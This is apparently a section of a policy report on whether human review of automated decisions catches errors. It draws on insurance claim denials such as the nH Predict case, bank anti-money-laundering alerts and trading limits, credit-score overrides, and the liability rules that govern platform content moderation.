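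No court had settled that question by late September 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves it for later. The judge had earlier dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise.

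The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is consistent with the allegations but does not prove that the tool caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong.

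The court has not yet certified the case as a class action. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert evidence supporting certification. In August, they were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

That memorandum sets out a theory of damages that could affect where insurers put doctors. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for human review and did not get it. Under this theory, a member could have a claim even if the denial was correct. An insurer could protect itself by having a physician make every decision or by removing the promise of human review from its documents, but neither step would necessarily catch more errors.

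The order also requires UnitedHealth to produce performance evaluations and pay records for the staff who recommend how much care patients should receive. These records may be better evidence of the quality of the review than a doctor's presence is. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, staff who overrode the algorithm risked discipline even when they were right.

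### What state laws ask of the doctor

California responded to such cases with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review how the software performs and revise it to improve its accuracy.

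Texas and Arizona passed related laws in 2025. The Texas law bars insurers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care as unnecessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

California's law therefore sets a minimum for the information a doctor must consider, which would rule out signing a denial without opening the file. None of the three laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors the doctor must catch, so a regulator may struggle to prove that a doctor who opens the file but barely looks at it broke the law.

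Older rules had not prevented batch signing either. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that some colleagues thought PxDx might fall into a legal grey zone, but the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

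### How many wrongful denials do appeals miss?

Patients who disagree with a denial can appeal, usually to the insurer first. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy organisation KFF, covers appeals over prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some kinds of treatment. It reports that insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed (about 380,000).

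KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures only as percentages and only for large insurers. These insurers denied 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The higher denial rate may not mean that insurers became stricter, because KFF weighted the new average by membership. This gives more weight to UnitedHealth, which has many members, a high denial rate and (in 2024) few requests per member.

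Neither analysis covers whether the unappealed denials were correct. Finding out requires reviewing a random sample, as the HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, did for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Coding experts and physicians examined 247 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. From these reviews, the office estimated that 13.3% of all such denials that week were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). The study did not separate automated decisions from others.

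That was about 1,631 wrongful denials in a week. Within three months, the insurers had reversed about 343 of them, mostly after appeals. The correction system as a whole therefore caught about 21% of wrongful denials, although the small sample makes this figure imprecise. The insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that somebody appealed, but most wrongful denials were never appealed.

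The 2019 results allow a rough estimate for 2024. If 13.3% of the 4.1 million denials were wrongful, there were about 545,000 wrongful denials. At a catch rate of 21%, insurers would have corrected 115,000 of them and missed 430,000. But patients appeal more often now than in 2019, when they challenged 7.5% of denials. Even if all 380,000 reversals in 2024 corrected wrongful denials, about 165,000 would have gone uncorrected.

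### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Applying the 80.7% reversal rate to every denial would give 3.3 million wrongful denials, six times the estimate from the random sample. The reversal rate overstates the share of denials that are wrongful because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and they often send documents that were missing from the original request. The lawsuit's 90% error rate has the same flaw.

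Suppose, for example, that 130 of 1,000 denials are wrongful, and that patients appeal half of the wrongful denials but only 5% of the correct ones. The insurer receives 65 appeals against wrongful denials and about 44 against correct ones. It reverses all 65 and 22 of the others, because new documents show that those patients qualify. The reversal rate is about 80%, although only 13% of the 1,000 denials were wrong on the original evidence.

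Insurers may also reverse denials to avoid a further review. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's public star rating. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. In 2025, Medicaid managed care insurers reversed only 47% of appealed denials, and marketplace insurers only 43%. The patients and services also differ, so the independent review may explain only some of the gap in reversal rates.

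Reversal rates can still help to locate a problem when they differ sharply between similar services. KFF summarises the inspector general's recent figures for care after a hospital stay:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

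Self-selection affects all three rows, so it cannot easily explain why insurers reversed almost every appealed denial for nursing facilities but fewer than half of the others. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in June 2024, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. These figures are not direct evidence about nH Predict, because they cover admission to a facility, while the lawsuit over the tool is about when UnitedHealth stopped paying for a stay. They do suggest that insurers should have doctors review nursing-facility denials more closely before sending them out.

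### Which checkpoint would find the most errors?

Doctors could catch more wrongful denials if they opened the files before signing off. But even with more time, a doctor who carefully applies the insurer's criteria will approve a denial that is wrong because those criteria are stricter than Medicare's. Many of the wrongful prior authorisation denials in the 2019 sample came from such criteria. One medical director refused a back scan for a 91-year-old with worsening pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment, which Medicare does not require.

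Appeals currently correct more individual denials than a random audit would. An auditor who examines 2% of denials can directly correct only about 2% of the wrongful ones, whereas appeals in 2019 corrected 21%. But an audit can uncover a cause that affects many cases. When the inspector general asked for the file on one denied $108 physiotherapy claim, the insurer found that its software had chosen the wrong tax number for the clinic, and that the same error might have affected 163 other claims. If a single faulty criterion caused 30% of wrongful denials, an insurer that removed it would prevent more errors than the 2019 appeals corrected. The best system would therefore combine random audits, to find faulty rules, with easy appeals, to correct the individual errors that remain.

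An insurer has little financial reason to pay for such audits. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If it wrongly denied $350 tests and every appeal succeeded, it would pay out an average of $17.50 per denial and keep $332.50, before the cost of handling appeals. Each successful appeal would have to cost the insurer $7,000, including the payout, to cancel the gain. Meanwhile, the doctor's signature helps the insurer argue that it followed the required process.

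The federal agency that runs Medicare audits samples of denials, but as of 2022 it did not calculate what share of them were inappropriate. This gap hurts patients most, because they pay the bill themselves, go without care or wait for an appeal. In the inspector general's recent figures, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Doctors and hospitals lose money when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already given. Taxpayers lose too, because Medicare pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, whether or not the member receives the care.

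## In banking, do penalties put human reviewers where errors are caught?

Regulators can inspect a bank's records and fine it without waiting for a customer to complain, so its mistakes are less likely to go unpunished than an insurer's wrongful denials. But the penalties push in different directions. Money-laundering law encourages banks to report anything an analyst can't rule out. Trading rules favour automatic limits that no trader can override, and fair-lending supervision makes it risky for a loan officer to disagree with a credit score. (Payment fraud is different again, because there the main question is who reimburses the victim.)

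### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to look for patterns typical of money laundering, such as repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, since American banks must report cash transactions above that amount. When the software raises an alert, an analyst examines the account and either closes the alert or escalates it. If the activity still looks suspicious after review, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

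A bank can be fined or prosecuted for failing to report laundering, but it loses little more than staff time by reporting an innocent customer. A safe harbour in American law protects it from a lawsuit over the report, and the customer is unlikely to complain because the bank must keep the report secret.

The economist Előd Takáts modelled the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, the bank can judge only imperfectly how suspicious each transaction is, and the government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. If the fine for failing to report is too high, the bank also reports transactions it barely suspects. In the extreme case it reports everything, so its reports don't help the government choose.

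A simplified version of the bank's decision is to report if

q × d × F > r

where q is the chance that the transaction is laundering, d the chance that the authorities later discover laundering the bank didn't report, F the fine and r the cost of a report. Suppose that a report costs $500 and d is 5%. The bank has 100,000 alerts, of which 1,000 have a 30% chance of being laundering, 10,000 a 2% chance and 89,000 a 0.2% chance. The authorities can investigate 1,000 reports and choose them at random. (All these figures are invented.)

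| Fine | Bank reports if the chance of laundering exceeds | Reports | Reports of real laundering | Real cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| $1 million | 1% | 11,000 | 500 | 45 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 678 | 7 |

The largest fine more than doubles the number of real cases the bank reports, but investigators find far fewer of them. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. But the fine can't fall too far, because it is also the bank's reason to monitor transactions.

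Real banks do not report everything. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so analysts and investigators screened out roughly 96% of alerts. At banks that kept track, a median of 4% of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from all institutions in the 2023 fiscal year.

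The 4% figure understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators don't choose them at random. They can search the database for a suspect's name years after a report is filed, without contacting the bank. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency says the main suspect was the subject of a related bank filing in about 87% of the cases it recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. That figure overstates the reports' usefulness, because it includes routine cash reports and a filing about a suspect may have contributed nothing to the case.

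The largest recent penalty was for a failure to monitor transactions. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left $18.3 trillion of customer activity unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. More careful analysts could not have caught suspicious transactions that never produced an alert. A large fine for this kind of failure gives banks a reason to improve their monitoring, even if fear of penalties also leads them to file weak reports.

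Regulators have tried to make it easier to close an alert. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed that a bank need not file a report merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, and need not document a decision not to file. This reduces the extra work that made reporting look like the safer choice. But if banks stop recording why they closed alerts, auditors will find it harder to check a sample of closed cases. In April 2026 the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing the risks of the models that banks use for this monitoring. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, lists the statement as rescinded.

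AI may reduce the number of alerts that people have to read. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that its system had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity with about 60% fewer alerts. These are a vendor's figures, and they don't show what share of laundering the system catches, because nobody knows how much both the old and new systems missed. If fear of fines made analysts report weak cases, an AI trained on their past decisions will also learn to report them.

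To measure how much laundering its analysts catch, a bank would need to know which closed alerts were really laundering. It seldom finds out, because successful launderers don't come forward and the police rarely tell the bank what became of a report. A second team can review a sample of closed alerts, but it sees the same account records and may make the same mistakes. The bank can also plant invented laundering cases among real alerts, but this only measures how well analysts catch schemes the testers thought of. The penalties clearly give analysts a reason to report when in doubt, but it isn't known whether the extra reports catch enough crime to justify the work.

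### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary tried to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened. The case allows a comparison between human and automatic checks on the same error, although a person made the mistake and the software was conventional, so no one was checking an AI system's judgment.

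The trader wanted to sell a basket of shares that tracked an index. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth more than $7,600. A field showing the basket's value would normally have exposed the mistake, but its data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on without checking other fields that showed the correct value.

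At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which stop an order and which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all at once without reading them. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the total value could not be found. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

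The FCA traces the orders through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader confirms the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| Execution system rejects | 7 | $7 billion |
| Execution system accepts | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
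| Orders never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended orders worth $418 billion, about 94% of the basket. Some of this was luck. The execution system rejected seven orders because data were missing and some markets were closed for a holiday. An algorithm that spread the sales over the day also helped the firm. Even so, a European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

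The monitoring teams did not stop the order. The team that usually watched such trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate any of 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were calling trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

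The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while looking at the firm's overall exposure to check a junior colleague's entry, according to the PRA. The screen should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. Eleven minutes earlier, the trader had clicked past the $196 billion total, so a clear number doesn't always help. The trader may have noticed the mistake this time because they opened the exposure screen to look for one, whereas the confirmation box was one more step in placing an order.

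An automatic limit on the basket's total value would have blocked the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. London had only a $2 billion limit on each share order within a basket. Eleven days after the incident, the firm added the $4 billion basket limit in London. It had already cut the limit on individual orders to $250 million.

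The new limits would not catch every typing error. If the trader had entered $580 million, ten times the intended amount, the basket would have been well under the $4 billion limit and would have set off only the soft block at $100 million. A person would still have had to notice the mistake, though probably among far fewer warnings. Automatic limits work for orders so large that nobody could have intended them, but catching smaller mistakes requires someone who knows what the client asked for.

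The regulators' penalties encouraged the right fixes. The regulators fined the firm, not the trader, and criticised its missing limits, badly designed pop-up and poor monitoring. The firm could not defend itself by showing that a person had approved the order, so the trader's click gave it little protection. The effect was close to enterprise liability, although the regulators still had to show that the firm had broken their rules.

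The fines may not have caused the repairs. Citigroup made the main changes within two weeks of losing $48 million and two years before it was fined. The PRA had repeatedly criticised its trading controls since 2018. The firm fixed most of the problems its internal reviews found, but London still lacked a limit that New York had used for nine years. Citigroup may have acted because of the loss, because it expected a penalty, or both.

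### Why a loan officer's judgment is a legal risk

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Banks usually set a minimum score and sometimes let loan officers override the result. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examiners, calls it a high-side override when an officer refuses an applicant who met the minimum score and the bank's other standard criteria, and a low-side override when an officer approves one who didn't.

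The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Discretion makes it easier for loan officers to discriminate, intentionally or not. The handbook therefore lists a relatively high rate of overrides as a risk factor, along with unclear guidance on when to allow them and poor records of the reasons for them.

Suppose a bank's minimum score is 660. One officer approves a white applicant who scores 640, because a stay in hospital explains her missed payments. Another officer refuses a Black applicant who scores 650 and gives a similar explanation. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) direct examiners to look for such cases, where a bank approves one applicant below the minimum score (a "low-side override") but refuses someone from a protected group who had an equal or higher score and the same grounds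 for an exception. The bank would then have to justify the difference. If it had allowed no overrides, it would have refused both applicants, and the examiner would have had no difference in treatment to question.

Under the handbook, banks have another reason to rely on the score. If a bank decides by score alone, treats everyone equally before scoring and uses the system lawfully, two applicants with different scored attributes are not "similarly situated", so giving them different results is not disparate treatment. Adding human review can therefore weaken the bank's legal protection. A loan officer's extra judgment gives an examiner something to question, whereas an extra reading helped the radiologist's defence in the mock-juror experiment.

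This concern dates from 1997, when the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* named "excessive overrides" as a misuse of scoring, though supervisors have never banned overrides. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, an article from the time, explains that frequent overrides could lead banks to apply their criteria unevenly, but that overrides were acceptable if banks made them fairly.

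Scoring systems also carry legal risk, and the OCC considers complex ones, such as those based on machine learning, the most likely to create fair-lending problems. Until recently, banks also faced legal risk from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. A scoring model could create this risk even if no employee treated anyone differently.

That risk has fallen. The OCC removed disparate impact from its handbook in July 2025. According to KPMG, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its rules in April 2026 to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims, but kept the ban on disparate treatment. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Opponents have challenged it in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027. National Mortgage Professional's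 *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says the rule moves the legal risk away from statistical outcomes and towards how lenders make and document decisions.

Banks now have a stronger legal reason to prefer a score to a loan officer's judgment. They may not act on it soon, since Bank Director reports that they are generally keeping their existing fair-lending and underwriting policies. Scoring also saves money and staff time, so if banks did remove more loan officers, researchers would have to separate the effect of the law from the effect of those savings.

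### Do overrides improve lending?

If loan officers usually make worse decisions than the score, banks lose little by removing the officers' discretion. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared human and algorithmic decisions in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, although people did about as well on simple, low-risk loans. A 2020 version by Jansen and colleagues reports a sample of 140,000 applications. The experiment did not test whether people improve an algorithm's decisions by reviewing them.

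Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to review, working with a company that supplies credit scores to businesses that let customers pay later. Half of these lenders, chosen at random, received a slider to adjust the score. This discretion reduced credit risk on average, according to a summary by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The benefit was larger for private customers without social media accounts, perhaps because the lender knew things about them that the scoring company could not easily find.

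Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then speaks to the applicant and a customer representative for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared profit under the officer's terms with profit under the AI's terms for loans approved in 2024. Officers reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, but increased it in 52% of cases.

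The company had brought loan officers back partly because a cap on interest rates had led its AI to reject too many applicants. As a result, 61% of the loans that officers approved were ones the AI had recommended refusing. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out bad loans that officers refused but the AI would have approved, as well as good loans that officers wrongly refused. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well officers catch the AI's errors.

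Officers added more value when they recorded information that is hard to put into a score, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower faced a lawsuit. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or didn't know the borrower's industry. They also did worse during peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner.

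In July 2024 the company began to count the default rate on each officer's recent loans explicitly in performance reviews. Afterwards, officers made better use of the hard-to-score information, and personal connections did less harm, but complex cases and fatigue did more. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed. Still, the results fit the idea that accountability can improve reviewers' motives but can't give them more time or energy.

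In another field experiment, Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that a few well-chosen overrides improved loan decisions, while excessive disagreement worsened them. Lu explains in the university's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Loan officers who could see the factors behind a recommendation did not disagree much more often, but they chose better when to disagree and noticed when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent. Together, officers and the algorithm wrongly refused fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

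A supervisor who looks only at the override rate would miss this improvement, because the rate barely changed. In 1997, the OCC told banks to review how overrides performed, which is more useful than counting them, but it rescinded that guidance in April 2026.

Even a bank that tracks overrides can observe only some of its mistakes. It can see whether a borrower approved through a low-side override repays, but after a high-side override it makes no loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a small random sample of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse, and accept some losses. Without such a test, a cautious officer can look successful while turning away good borrowers.

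On this evidence, discretion is useful when an officer has information that the score lacks and enough time to consider it. Fair-lending supervisors have good reason to examine overrides, since doing so protects applicants from unequal treatment. But a bank that responds by banning all overrides also loses the ones that would have corrected the score.

### Checking the model before anyone uses it

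Banks can also look for errors before a model makes any decisions. In model validation, experts test whether a model works as expected and where it is unreliable. They can compare its predictions with the outcomes of thousands of past loans and find, for instance, that it underestimates defaults in one industry. Like the faulty threshold in breast screening, this pattern is easier to see in pooled results than in individual cases.

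From 2011, the main American guidance on model risk was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally takes place before a model's first use, and banks should keep comparing predictions with results afterwards. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has been validated, it should consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

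The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Useful clinical review requires similar conditions.

The legal pressure to do this is weak. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. In June 2026, The Financial Express reported that regulators were increasing their scrutiny of banks' AI, but a formal request for information on the subject was still only planned.

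The guidance also does not cover simple rule-based software, such as a fixed limit on the size of an order. Testing one model at a time would be a poor way to find the gap in Citigroup's controls. The PRA criticised the firm for testing its trading systems separately without following an order through all of them. Sending a very large test order through the whole process might have revealed that London lacked a limit on the total.

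Banks have a financial reason to validate credit models even without legal pressure, because they bear the loss when a borrower defaults. They have less reason to look for applicants the model wrongly refuses, because the bank loses only the profit on the loan, while the applicant may lose a home or a business. A bank that validates a model only to protect its profits may therefore tolerate wrongful refusals that would be worth correcting if it also counted the harm to applicants.

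## In content moderation, does the law send human reviewers to the mistakes?

A social media user whose post is removed can tell the platform it made a mistake, whereas a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The user's complaint comes late in the process. Software scans posts as they appear, and users report some of those it misses. The platform removes the post, restricts it or refers it to a person. In the European Union, it must tell the user what it did and why. The user can then appeal to the platform and, if that fails, to an independent dispute body or a court.

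People can examine only a small share of these decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million restrictions that eight large platforms reported to an EU database for the second half of 2025. Reviewing each one for a minute would have required about 12,000 full-time staff. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Some other labels are hard to believe. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their decisions as fully automated, although their own published reports describe extensive automation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it made them on the day the content appeared.

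### Two mistakes with different prices

A platform can wrongly remove a permitted post or wrongly keep a forbidden one. Facebook's figures suggest it makes the second mistake far more often. It reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the items it acts on broke the rules, and a recall of 0.52, meaning that it finds 52% of the items that broke them. Facebook also reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms. If both measures applied to all of these actions, about 7 million were mistakes and about 152 million violations went undetected.

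These totals are very rough because platforms don't seem to measure recall the same way. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, which would mean its software misses almost everything.

The two mistakes also carry unequal legal risks. If a platform leaves up a harmful post, a person the post defames, the owner of a film it copies or a regulator may take action against the platform. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

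If a platform removes a lawful post, the author has usually lost little money and has agreed to terms that allow removal. American law also gives platforms broad protection when they decide what to publish. A platform that cared only about lawsuits would therefore delete anything doubtful wherever the law made it liable for keeping posts. But platforms earn money from what people post, so they have a reason not to delete too much.

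### From Prodigy to Section 230

After two early American rulings, an online service could reduce its legal risk by getting rid of its moderators. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an online service that did not check what appeared in its forums, was not liable for defamatory statements it knew nothing about. Its rival Prodigy presented itself as suitable for families, screened posts for offensive words and had volunteers enforce its guidelines. An anonymous Prodigy user accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. In 1995, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of the accusation because it exercised editorial control.

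Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and it also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied the first protection even to a platform that had received complaints about defamatory posts. The court reasoned that holding platforms liable once they had been notified would encourage them to delete whatever anyone complained about. Under such a rule, Stratton Oakmont, whose founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, could have silenced its critics by writing to Prodigy.

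Section 230 removed the penalty for checking posts but did not reward platforms for checking them well. In the earlier worked example, a firm saved money through smaller payouts. A platform with immunity has no payouts to reduce, so catching a mistake saves it nothing in court, and proof of review adds little legal protection. What it reviews depends mainly on users, advertisers and publicity. But the immunity has exceptions, including copyright and federal criminal law, where Congress has given platforms other reasons to act.

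### Why a complaint can lead to deletion without review

The safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a platform from paying damages for a user's copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. The user can send a counter-notice, and the platform can then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The platform does not have to decide who is right at any point in this process.

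A simple model shows how this affects human review. Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a post that has a probability q of being unlawful. Deleting the post carries no legal risk, but if it was lawful, the platform loses business worth D. A reviewer who is always right would cost k. Review is cheaper than automatic deletion only if

(1 − q) × D > k

In a hypothetical case, half of complaints are justified, a review costs 50 cents, and losing an ordinary user's lawful post costs the platform 10 cents. A review would save the platform an average of 5 cents, so it deletes the post unread. If the author is an advertiser whose anger would cost the platform $1,000, a review would save an average of $500. The platform's calculation leaves out the loss to the author and to people who wanted to read the post. Liability after notice therefore encourages platforms to review the posts most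 valuable to them, not necessarily those most likely to be lawful.

Congress used a similar design in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and it has no counter-notice process. This gives platforms little legal reason to check requests carefully, though the imbalance may be justified when each extra hour does serious harm.

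Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. From 2018, companies risked fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures, though not for a single wrong decision. They risked no equivalent fine for removing lawful posts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced most of this system in 2024.

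### Have platforms removed too much?

Sjoera Nas tested the theory for the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom in *The Multatuli Project* (2004). She posted a nineteenth-century text by the writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained to them on behalf of an invented copyright owner. Seven of the ten removed the text. The test was small and old, and it did not measure what the providers would have done without a threat of liability.

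Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample of more than 1,800 real copyright takedown requests from a set of 108 million, most of which concerned Google's search results. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. About another 28% were of questionable validity, for example because the use might have been lawful. Copyright owners had used automated systems to send many of the requests, so someone on their side could have caught a mismatch before it reached the platform. The sample does not show how often platforms wrongly accepted doubtful requests.

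The German evidence is more reassuring. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed or blocked about 27% of the roughly 215,000 items that people reported under NetzDG, and Twitter acted on about 11% of some 265,000. A 2020 evaluation by the law professor Martin Eifert for the German justice ministry found no clear evidence of widespread over-removal. But low removal rates don't rule it out. If only 5% of the reports were justified, removing 27% would be far too many. Platforms also checked reported posts against their own rules, so some removals made under legal pressure may have looked like ordinary enforcement.

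*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the research group The Future of Free Speech, reports a much higher figure. Its researchers tracked comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, and had lawyers assess samples of those that disappeared. Depending on the country and platform, 87.5% to 99.7% of the sampled comments were lawful. The researchers could not see who had deleted a comment or why. It may have been removed as spam, for instance, or because the owner of the page found it rude.

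A lawful post can still break a platform's rules. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. So the share of deleted posts that were lawful is a poor measure of mistakes, and a worse measure of liability's effect. The evidence for over-removal is strongest where complaints arrive in bulk and the recipient has little reason to examine them. It is weaker for large platforms under NetzDG. Those platforms employed many reviewers and faced fines only for systematic failures.

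### Human review of complaints in Europe

Under the DSA, a platform can still be liable after notice, but it does not lose its protection merely by looking for illegal content in good faith, which avoids the Prodigy problem. Users also have the right to challenge a decision, whether the platform removed their post or rejected their report. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from deciding them solely by automated means. Most small companies are exempt.

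In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million appealed decisions whose outcomes they disclosed, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, blogger Maynard's tally of the platforms' own reports. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

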